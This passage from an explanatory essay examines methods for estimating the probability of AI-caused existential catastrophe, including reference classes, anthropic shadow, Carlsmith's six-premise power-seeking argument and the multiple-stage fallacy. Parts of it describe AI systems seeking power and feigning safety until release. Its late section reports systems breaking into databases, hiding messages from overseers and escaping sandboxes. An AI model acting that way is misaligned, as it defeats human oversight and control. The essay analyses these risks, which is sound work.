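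Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever uniquely correct, and that this is a bigger problem for some events than for others. An insurer's estimate of someone's accident risk might change by 20% with a different dataset, which is tolerable. Reference classes for political events fit less closely. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggested treating a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. The fit is worse still for human extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or deadly accidents about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

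Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to large ones. Physicists can estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. We have no similar model of AI development and governance.

The remaining option is to rely on judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who judges tiny risks well. They imagine two forecasters who answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so they would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%. To be 95% sure of coming out ahead, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a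 trillion under the Brier score, two standard ways of scoring forecasts. The scores hardly differ because few questions have true probabilities below 1%, and the error on each of those barely affects the score.

The example is right about ordinary track records, but the error can be detected, contrary to their claim. If a forecaster gave each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happened, that would be strong evidence of overestimation, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. A tournament could include hundreds of questions about rare events, but it couldn't show that skill at judging, say, the risk of dam failures carries over to AI.

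They conclude that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, an extinction forecast with no method behind it can't justify, for instance, a ban on publicly releasing AI models, though they don't object to academics or companies making such forecasts. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks.

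### Whether policy can do without a number

A wide range of estimates can still be informative. Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide for setting a budget, but it conflicts with estimates of one in a billion or 90%. This reply works only if the reference classes are relevant to AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Alexander argues that people do know something relevant. Someone with no knowledge would have to say 50%, and most people find that too high because they know that technologies rarely destroy the world.

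The 50% estimate doesn't follow from ignorance, because the same reasoning would give 50% each to extinction, permanent subjugation and a good future, which adds up to 150%. But anyone who rejects a high estimate because past technologies didn't end the world is already using those technologies as a reference class.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes a similar point about policy in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of doom as optimistic, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to be called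 optimistic. That implies a rough threshold of their own, around 0.015%.

A simple calculation shows how a decision can imply a probability. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth (all invented figures). It pays for itself if the risk is above p, where

p × 10% × $100 trillion = $10 billion

so p = 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. It could also reject the rule because it would violate people's rights, which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position and doesn't imply any particular probability.

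The calculation also needs the effect of the rule, the 10%, which we can't get from an estimate of the overall risk. One reader of the essay noted that this is easier for asteroids, because we can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes and then subtract the risk a deflection mission would prevent. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions.

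Declining to give a number doesn't make a decision neutral. If governments wait for a well-founded estimate before acting, development continues, which is the right policy only if the risk is low enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a technology humanity might not survive would justify precautions even if the chance of developing it within a decade were only 1%. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay told them that they can't be confident restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it.

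They answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people. This is a principle about legitimate government, and a person could accept it while thinking the risk is 20%. Their 2026 essay says that precaution is sometimes warranted but needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm does, especially if a less restrictive policy could deal with the same danger. Their argument is a good reason not to treat any single figure as a measurement, but it is not evidence that the true risk is small.

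### What people mean by the "outside view"

Forecasters often call a top-down estimate the "outside view" and reasoning from the details of a case the "inside view". Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people now use "outside view" for several quite different practices:

- Reference class forecasting, or looking at how often similar events happened in similar situations.
- Extrapolating a trend, such as growth in world output.
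- Making several estimates by different methods and averaging them with intuitive weights.
- Correcting for a suspected bias, for instance by pushing back a predicted date because enthusiasts expect AI too soon.
- Deferring to a large group, such as surveyed experts or financial markets.
- Distrusting an idea because it sounds weird or like science fiction.
- Appealing to a prior, even if it comes from raw intuition.
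- Using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when very powerful AI will arrive.

Kokotajlo also lists Cotra's model among the things people call the inside view, along with causal models, subject expertise and trusting a few chosen people.

"Outside view" originally meant roughly reference-class forecasting, which researchers have evidence improves forecasts. Kokotajlo worries that people trust other practices because they go by the same name. Someone who says that "on the outside view" AI catastrophe is unlikely might have a dataset, or might just find the idea strange. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class.

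Kokotajlo thinks reference classes work best for things that have happened many times. He therefore considers it backwards to say, as somebody he quotes did, that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI take off. After a comment from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he also distinguished reference classes from analogies, with a reference class needing a larger sample and a closer resemblance. By that standard, "AI is like a new species" and "AI is like electricity" are both analogies, and a percentage calculated from either deserves less trust than one calculated from an insurer's records.

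Some readers found Kokotajlo's proposed ban on the term "outside view" excessive. One reader still uses it to mean reasoning from patterns rather than from mechanisms, without implying that reasoning from patterns is more scientific. That distinction seems useful, and people can keep it while doing what Kokotajlo mainly asks, which is to say which method they used.

### What survivors can observe

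The survivor bias that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined for natural risks also affects the technology class, because nobody would be left to record an invention that wiped out humans. It has little effect on the species class, since we can find the bones of animals that humans wiped out.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often observer-destroying catastrophes occur. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with a 50% chance of a huge catastrophe, which leaves survivors 10% of the time. Catastrophe strikes 500 planets and 50 of those keep their observers. The other 500 escape. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to look back, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. With P for the chance of catastrophe and Q for the chance of surviving it, the share is

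PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) measures the bias with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter", the true rate divided by the observed rate. Here it is 50% ÷ 9.1% = 5.5. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, Q, the probability of survival, is zero and every observer sees a record with no catastrophes. On that view, 81 harmless inventions would be no evidence of safety, and the estimate would stay at the prior of 50%.

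Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this effect is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. What we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and it doesn't matter that we could not easily have had different evidence. The algebra shows how both sides reach their answers. Suppose a planet has k catastrophes in n periods and its observers survive them all. The probability of that history is proportional to

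Pᵏ × Qᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If Q doesn't depend on P, the factor Qᵏ is the same for every value of P and cancels out when we compare those values. This leaves the formula we would use if we ignored observer selection. The shadow appears only if we then divide by the probability that anyone survived, (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ, which takes our survival as given, whereas Thomas counts it as evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow* likewise concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine.

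According to the shadow argument, nuclear war could have destroyed humanity during the Cold War in 99% of possible worlds, and we would still find ourselves in one of the rest. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* criticises this argument by considering a universe with 100 low-risk worlds and 100 high-risk ones. If the risk were 1% in each low-risk world and 99% in each high-risk one, about 99 low-risk worlds and one high-risk world would survive, so a survivor should be 99% confident of living in a low-risk world.

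*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argues the opposite, comparing the problem with the argument that the universe must have been designed because its physical constants suit life. If many universes exist, some will suit life by chance. Similarly, if many worlds faced nuclear war, some would survive however dangerous it was, so our survival needn't mean the risk was low. This argument is strongest if every world shared the same unknown risk and all we knew was that at least one had survived. But we also know that our world survived, which is much less likely if the risk was high. That supports Thomas's view, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on which hypothesis is true.

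Smaller disasters provide some evidence that doesn't depend on settling this. A technological accident that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so observer selection would barely distort the count of such accidents.

### When the rate changes

The formulas for a clean record also assume that the risk is the same in every period. Suppose AI's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe starts at 0.01% and doubles each year (again, invented figures). The chance of getting through the first ten years safely would be 90%. The risks in the next three years would be about 10%, 20% and 41%, for a combined risk of 58%. A forecaster who had seen only ten safe years and used the t/(T + t) rule would estimate 3/13, or 23%, for the same three years, and nothing in the record would show that this was too low.

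*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls a version of this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a person who has never seen a larger river thinks a small one is mighty. Many past predictions of sudden change were wrong, but if that were enough to rule out the next one, no change could ever be bigger than those before it. Its best example is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. That was true until around 2013, when the human stopped adding anything. Someone who had calculated a base rate from the earlier matches would have confidently predicted that the human would keep helping, and would have been wrong. Software development may be changing in a similar way. In 2025 *AI as Normal Technology* stressed how much of an AI product people still had to code by hand,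 and a year later the reply reported that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had written about 90% of its own code.

Rates can also fall. Computer worms once caused billions of dollars in damage, and Kapoor and Narayanan credit automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws with making systems much harder to attack. A forecaster who extrapolated from the worst years would have expected far more damage than occurred. Whether AI's risk is rising or falling depends on whether its abilities are growing faster than people's control over them, which can't be learned from a count of past inventions or extinct mammals.

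## Multiplying the steps of one pathway

A forecaster who distrusts every reference class can instead describe how a catastrophe would happen and estimate the probability of each step. The best-known attempt for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It covers a single pathway, in which people build AI systems with goals nobody intended, lose control of them and never regain it. The argument has six premises, and the probability of each is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

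| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research or hacking), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
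| Serious failure: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith describes the numbers as subjective and unstable, and gives them mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard for people to see where they disagree.

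### The reasons behind the numbers

The 65% for feasibility comes from forecasts of AI progress that the report doesn't discuss, and readers can substitute their own. The 80% for incentives reflects an expectation that many useful jobs require planning and an understanding of the wider world. A collection of narrow, specialised systems might do those jobs just as well, which is why the figure isn't higher.

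Alignment difficulty is harder to judge. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because current training methods reward measurable behaviour and give developers little control over the goals behind it. But the premise is about the easier task of building a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and developers can restrict its abilities and access. Training hard against every visible attempt to gain power might also help a lot.

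It's also unclear how often a dangerous system would look attractive enough to deploy. It might pretend to be safe until its release, but only if it cared about being released, stood to gain from it and escaped detection by people looking for this behaviour. Companies might also knowingly release a dangerous system because it was very profitable, because managers overrated their ability to control it, or because a competitor was about to release something similar. Weighing all this, Carlsmith settled on 40%.

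The estimate is 65% because serious failures are fairly likely if dangerous systems are tempting to deploy. Many organisations will be able to deploy them, some will be reckless, and the world's record on climate change gives little reason to expect good international coordination. But $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake of that size. Smaller accidents would probably come first and give them a chance to react.

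Damage of $1 trillion is far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. Carlsmith thinks a bad accident could lead to product recalls, new laws and even global bans, just as nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power. Those responses could fail if AI abilities grow very quickly, or if safe systems are so much weaker than unsafe ones that cautious organisations can't compete. A system could also behave well for years after its release because it expects a better opportunity later. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that such failures would lead to disempowerment, since a world that has already suffered them is in serious trouble but might still recover.

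### The same argument in fewer steps, and in reverse

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Inputs don't have to be extreme to produce this range, since six steps at 46% each multiply to about 1% and six at 86% multiply to about 40%. Carlsmith's own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which arguments were fresh in mind.

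An appendix repeats the calculation with three premises, partly to test whether the answer depended on the number of steps. The probability of feasibility stays at 65%. The probability that alignment is difficult falls to 35%, because this premise no longer assumes strong incentives. The final premise, that the deployed systems disempower humanity catastrophically, has a probability of 20%. The product is 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 4.6%.

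This is slightly inconsistent with the longer version. The shorter argument drops the requirement for strong incentives, so it covers every future the longer one covers and possibly some others. Its product therefore can't be below 5.1%, which requires the final premise to be at least 23%. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, but it shows how hard it is to keep even one person's conditional probabilities consistent.

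The appendix also turns the argument around and asks how humanity might avoid this catastrophe. The six premises then become six places where the pathway can stop, and their probabilities add up:

| Where the pathway stops | Calculation | Share of futures |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems aren't feasible | 35% | 35.0% |
| Incentives are weak | 65% × 20% | 13.0% |
| Alignment isn't much harder | 52% × 60% | 31.2% |
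| No serious failure | 20.8% × 35% | 7.3% |
| Failures stop short of disempowerment | 13.5% × 60% | 8.1% |
| Disempowerment isn't a catastrophe | 5.4% × 5% | 0.3% |

The total is about 95%, as it must be with the same inputs. Putting the argument this way makes it easier to see what the optimism depends on. Slow progress accounts for more than a third of the safe futures, and successful containment of a serious failure for less than a tenth. Carlsmith found the cross-check somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

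In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the estimate to above 10%, but gave no new figures for the premises. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. This probability has no deadline and isn't limited to power-seeking systems, so we can't tell whether Carlsmith's estimate for the original pathway has changed since 2022.

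### Why the product is a lower bound

A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false. The full probability is therefore a sum:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe with at least one premise false)

The multiplication gives only the first term. Carlsmith describes three ways to skip a premise:

- Someone deploys a dangerous system by accident, although it never looked attractive to deploy.
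- Researchers build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.
- A system seeks power without meeting the definition in the feasibility premise, for instance because it is less capable or plans less.

Carlsmith would add "a percentage point or two" for cases like these. A rough calculation suggests this is reasonable. By Carlsmith's estimates, incentives are weak in 13% of futures, and alignment isn't much harder in another 31%. If 3% of those futures (an invented figure) ended in such a catastrophe anyway, they would add 0.44 × 3% = 1.3 percentage points. If 20% did, the addition would be almost 9 points, more than the main pathway contributes.

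The estimate also excludes catastrophes in which people use obedient AI systems to seize power, catastrophes that misaligned systems cause without seeking power, and any that happen after 2070. So the 5% is a lower bound on Carlsmith's probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and the full probability is probably well above it.

The product isn't a lower bound on other people's probability of catastrophe. A reader who puts alignment difficulty at 4% instead of 40% gets a product of 0.5%, and scenarios that skip a premise are unlikely to make up the difference.

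### How other people filled in the premises

A dozen reviewers responded to the report, and most gave their own probability for each premise. They included the philosophers David Thorstad, David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, and the AI researchers Ben Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo. One reviewer in the table was anonymous.

| | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Serious failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
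|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
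| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the spread in the products. Kokotajlo's product is more than 100 times Garfinkel's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 5 on alignment difficulty, about 3 on disempowerment, and about 2.6 on feasibility, and the other three premises together contribute another factor of 2.6. Thorstad's product is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for a factor of 400 × 80 = 32,000.

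Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power. Thorstad wanted a better argument that systems with many different goals would seek power at all, and doubted that humanity could lose power permanently. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be hard, saw many ways the world might never get a useful warning, and doubted it would respond well if it did. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of the six answers, partly because he worried that multiplying many steps gives too low a number. A group of superforecasters who later worked through the same premises arrived at 1%.

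Two reviewers can disagree about the individual steps and still reach nearly the same total. Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both ended up near 2%. Wallace thought such systems probably wouldn't exist by 2070 but would be very dangerous if they did. The anonymous reviewer was almost sure they would exist but gave only a 10% chance of a serious failure, because accidents would give people time to correct the problem.

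Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gave the highest product. In *Comments on Carlsmith*, Soares (2021) assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version, for a product of 77%. Soares thought even this was a bit low, because he had made the estimate quickly, without properly correcting for the effect of splitting the question into steps, and because it left out catastrophes that could happen without all three premises being true. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that powerful AI would take longer than expected.

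Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly an AI system could become able to defeat everyone. Soares expects this ability to depend mainly on the quality of the system's thinking and to arrive in a jump, because a system that has worked out 90% of how to build a microscopic weapon doesn't have 90% of a weapon. If so, there would be little time between the first dangerous system and an unbeatable one, and few chances to learn from accidents. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and improved gradually, and that a system almost able to build advanced nanotechnology could probably already do impressive things. Carlsmith also found it harder to explain how one system could defeat the world without nanotechnology, biotechnology or nearly unlimited hacking ability.

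This argument is directly relevant to disempowerment. Forecasters who expect AI to improve gradually can expect several rounds of accidents followed by responses such as recalls, new laws or treaties. Those who expect a sudden jump have little reason to count on such responses.

### Using distributions instead of single numbers

The reviewers' answers vary so much that a single figure for each step may seem overconfident. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) instead uses a range of answers for each step. The method came from a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when there are so many stars. Bates asked readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk a version of Carlsmith's questions without the 2070 deadline, and 42 people replied.

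For each step, a computer then picked one person's answer at random. It multiplied these answers and did this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The ordinary average was 9.6%, but Bates presented 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, as the best estimate and argued that we probably live in a low-risk world.

A two-step example shows why the typical product is so much lower than the average. Suppose each step has a probability of either 10% or 90%, we consider both values equally likely, and the steps are unrelated. There are four equally likely combinations:

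- 10% × 10% = 1%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 90% × 90% = 81%

The median is 9% and the mean is 25%. One low step is enough to make a product small, and a high step can't offset it, because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. With more steps, at least one is more likely to be low, so most products are small and a few large ones pull the mean above the median.

The mean is the right figure for a decision that has to be made now, as it was for rival reference classes. If the median estimate of the chance of a claim were 9% and the mean 25%, an insurer who charged $9 for $100 of cover would lose $16 per policy on average. Likewise, Bates's simulation supports the mean of 9.6% rather than the median of 1.6%.

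The distribution is useful for a different decision, whether to do more research first. If a study could show whether the risk was 1% or 81%, we could save money if it was 1% and take drastic action if it was 81%. Bates recommends this kind of research, starting with whether people could contain a misaligned system. Respondents who called themselves experts gave about a 3 in 4 chance that containment would fail, while the others gave roughly even odds. This accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals.

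More seriously, the simulation mixes different people's answers. In the two-step example, suppose one underlying fact gives both steps a 10% chance or both a 90% chance. The product is then 1% or 81%, and its mean rises from 25% to 41%, although each step still averages 50%. The chain rule gives the same answer. If the first step happens, we're probably in the 90% case, so the probability of the second step rises to 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%.

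People's answers do seem to be related in this way. Somebody who is too optimistic about alignment is probably too optimistic about containment as well. After a reader raised the objection, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together before averaging. The mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.6% when the computer mixed answers from different respondents. Bates considered an error of that size tolerable when the inputs are uncertain by factors of ten, but the difference matters to anyone choosing between the two figures. The 17.3% figure seems the better summary of what the respondents believed, because combining an optimist's answer about alignment with a pessimist's answer about containment produces a view that nobody holds.

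In a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection works. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the connections between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears.

### What events have settled since 2021

As of late 2026, feasibility is close to certain. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) describes a huge improvement in AI agents over the previous year and AI-driven breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science. It also mentions AI systems that broke into outside databases and exchanged messages designed to be invisible to their human overseers. It would be very surprising if no system met every part of Carlsmith's definition by 2070, though people can still argue about whether today's systems do.

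The incentives are also clear, since companies are competing to build and sell systems that plan and act for themselves. Some doubt remains because a design that doesn't fit the definition could be more competitive.

If we set both premises to 100% and leave the rest of Carlsmith's 2021 numbers alone, the product is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 9.9%, almost double the original. At 95% each, it is 8.9%. Doing the same with the reviewers' answers changes some of them far more:

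| | Original product | With feasibility and incentives at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Anonymous | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 28% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% | 63% |

Wallace's estimate is no longer close to the anonymous reviewer's, because most of Wallace's optimism came from expecting slow progress. These estimates aren't the reviewers' current views, and some reviewers may have changed their minds about the other premises. But how reassuring an estimate from 2021 or 2022 is now depends partly on how much it relied on powerful AI being far away.

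The four remaining probabilities already assume that such systems are feasible and that the incentives are strong, so learning that both are true is no reason to change them, though learning that it happened early is. Carlsmith noted, when he put alignment difficulty at only 40%, that 50 years is a long time to make progress, and developers have had far less. An early start also leaves more years before 2070 for something to go wrong. Soares would also give much better odds of survival if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

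Recent accidents are evidence both for and against catastrophe. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted that they can't prevent their models from breaking out of sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, which makes alignment look harder. But the accidents so far have been far from catastrophic, and companies and officials have reacted to them. The essay therefore gives people a better chance than it did a year earlier of catching a misaligned system in time, though still only 30%. The product of its steps rose from 37.5% to 42%.

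With feasibility and incentives at 100%, raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% would bring Carlsmith's product to 15%. If alignment difficulty stayed at 40% and the accidents made people more careful, lowering serious failure to 50% and disempowerment to 30%, the product would be 5.7%, close to its original value.

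## Whether multiplying steps gives too low a number

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers, Kokotajlo and Soares, suspected that his method had made his estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. It consists of splitting an outcome into many steps and underestimating the probability of each, which makes the final probability too low.

His main example comes from American politics. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from a crowded early race to the party convention, and gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination,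 and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method. About one in fifty events with a 2% probability should happen, and Yudkowsky chose this case after the forecast had gone wrong. The difference between 25% and 74% is more informative, but bettors in March 2016 also knew the delegate count and the latest polls, which Silver couldn't have known in August. Silver still put Trump's chances at considerably less than 20% in late 2015, so he may have underrated Trump whatever method he used.

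### Failing to condition on earlier steps

Yudkowsky describes three errors that can make the product too low. He thinks the most important is estimating a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

Suppose, as in the earlier two-step example, that every step has a 90% chance in a high-risk world and a 10% chance in a low-risk one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. With three steps, a careless forecaster multiplies three 50% chances and gets 12.5%. The true probability is the average of the products in the two worlds:

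0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each step. The first step is nine times as likely in a high-risk world as in a low-risk one, so if it happens, the probability of a high-risk world rises from 50% to 90%.

| Steps that have happened | Chance that the world is high-risk | Chance of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
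| One | 90% | 82% |
| Two | 98.8% | 89% |

The product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%.

The error grows with the number of steps. With six steps, careless multiplication gives 1.6%, the same as Silver's estimate, while the true probability is 26.6%. Someone who had watched the first four steps happen should give the last two an 81% chance, not far from the market's 74%. The two worlds are invented, but Trump's stages did share causes. He may have been a better campaigner than Silver thought, which would have helped him at every stage. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* points to another link between the stages, since by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to work in his favour.

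Silver knew how conditional probability works, but Yudkowsky suspects that people who only imagine a surprise change their minds much less than people who see it happen. Soares adds that if the first few steps on someone's list come true, that person probably understands the subject, which makes the rest of the list more believable. Carlsmith agreed with Soares.

Carlsmith also thought one of his own estimates might be too low. Soares argued that few AI systems would be capable of doing $1 trillion of damage but incapable of killing everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his figure for disempowerment to reflect a closer link between damage on that scale and disempowerment. A hypothetical increase from 40% to 60% would have raised his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

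A rough model shows how much a shared cause could matter. Suppose there is an even chance that the world will handle AI competently, and that the chances of three of Carlsmith's steps depend on this as follows (all the figures for the two worlds are invented):

| | Competent world | Incompetent world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Serious failure | 40% | 90% | 65% |
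| Disempowerment | 15% | 65% | 40% |
| All three | 1.2% | 35.1% | 18.2% |

The average for each step matches Carlsmith's estimate. Multiplying the averages gives 10.4%, but the true chance of all three steps in this model is 18.2%. Including his other three premises, the total would be 9.0% instead of 5.1%. Carlsmith did try to condition each estimate on the earlier steps, so 9.0% would be the correct total in this model if he had completely failed to do that.

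Links between steps can also make the product too high. A serious AI accident might frighten governments into acting, which would make disempowerment less likely. Suppose that in half of all worlds the first step has a 90% chance and the second 10%, and in the other half the chances are reversed. Each step looks 50% likely, so multiplying them as if they were independent gives 25%, but the true probability of both happening is 9%.

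### Optional steps and cautious numbers

Another error is to treat an optional step as if it were required. Silver's last stage was a fight at the convention, and Trump avoided it by winning enough delegates beforehand. Carlsmith's total is likewise only a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his steps did not.

Soares thought Carlsmith's total was well below the true risk, partly because of such cases. Carlsmith replied that nearly any AI takeover would meet most of his premises, such as the one requiring more than $1 trillion of damage. He didn't think the exceptions came close to accounting for half of the risk. If he was right, including them would less than double his estimate.

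The remaining error comes from avoiding extreme probabilities. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and a forecaster splits it into ten steps. To get the right answer, the steps must average about 97.8%. A forecaster who is uneasy about going above 90% and gives every step 90% will get 35%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to do this. He also thinks a sceptic will be tempted to list more steps.

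If people tend to give each step a probability near 50%, *n* steps will multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% falls between those figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. Soares's own probabilities for Carlsmith's three-premise version had multiplied to 77%, and he guessed that he would get a lower number with six premises. He got 69%, even though he knew about the problem and was trying to avoid it.

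Carlsmith's three-premise cross-check can't show whether multiplying steps gives too low a number, because he tried to make his probabilities consistent across versions of the argument. Giving each version to different people would be a better test.

Multiplying the probabilities of many claims doesn't have to produce a tiny number. The original 37.5% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%* is the product of eleven such probabilities, which requires an average of about 91% per claim.

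### The case for multiplying anyway

The chain rule is a theorem, so if every step is required and every conditional probability is right, the product is right, however many steps there are. The three errors Yudkowsky describes all concern what people put into the formula. He still recommends never estimating this way, because he doesn't trust people to put in the right numbers.

The programmer Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had ridiculed his estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them) would work. Kaufman had multiplied the chances of avoiding a long list of possible failures. He answered that each probability assumed success at the earlier steps. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would prove too expensive, because a society that had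 got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had left out reviving the body itself because he gave it less than a 0.1% chance.

Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. In his first version, several vague "other" categories added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and account for them all. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person's freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one reason might be that cryonics had become a big, successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely too. The commenter doubted that anyone could adjust about 30 probabilities for possibilities like that.

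Kaufman argues more broadly that going through the steps makes people notice what could go wrong, which helps counter the common habit of expecting plans to run smoothly. He also says that businesses routinely estimate what share of a website's visitors will sign up and what share of those will pay, and that this works much better than guessing the final figure.

This example is less helpful for AI. If 200 of 1,000 visitors sign up and 20 of those 200 pay, the business has measured a 10% payment rate among people who had already signed up, which is the conditional probability it needs. Nobody has data on worlds where AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, so a forecaster has to imagine those worlds.

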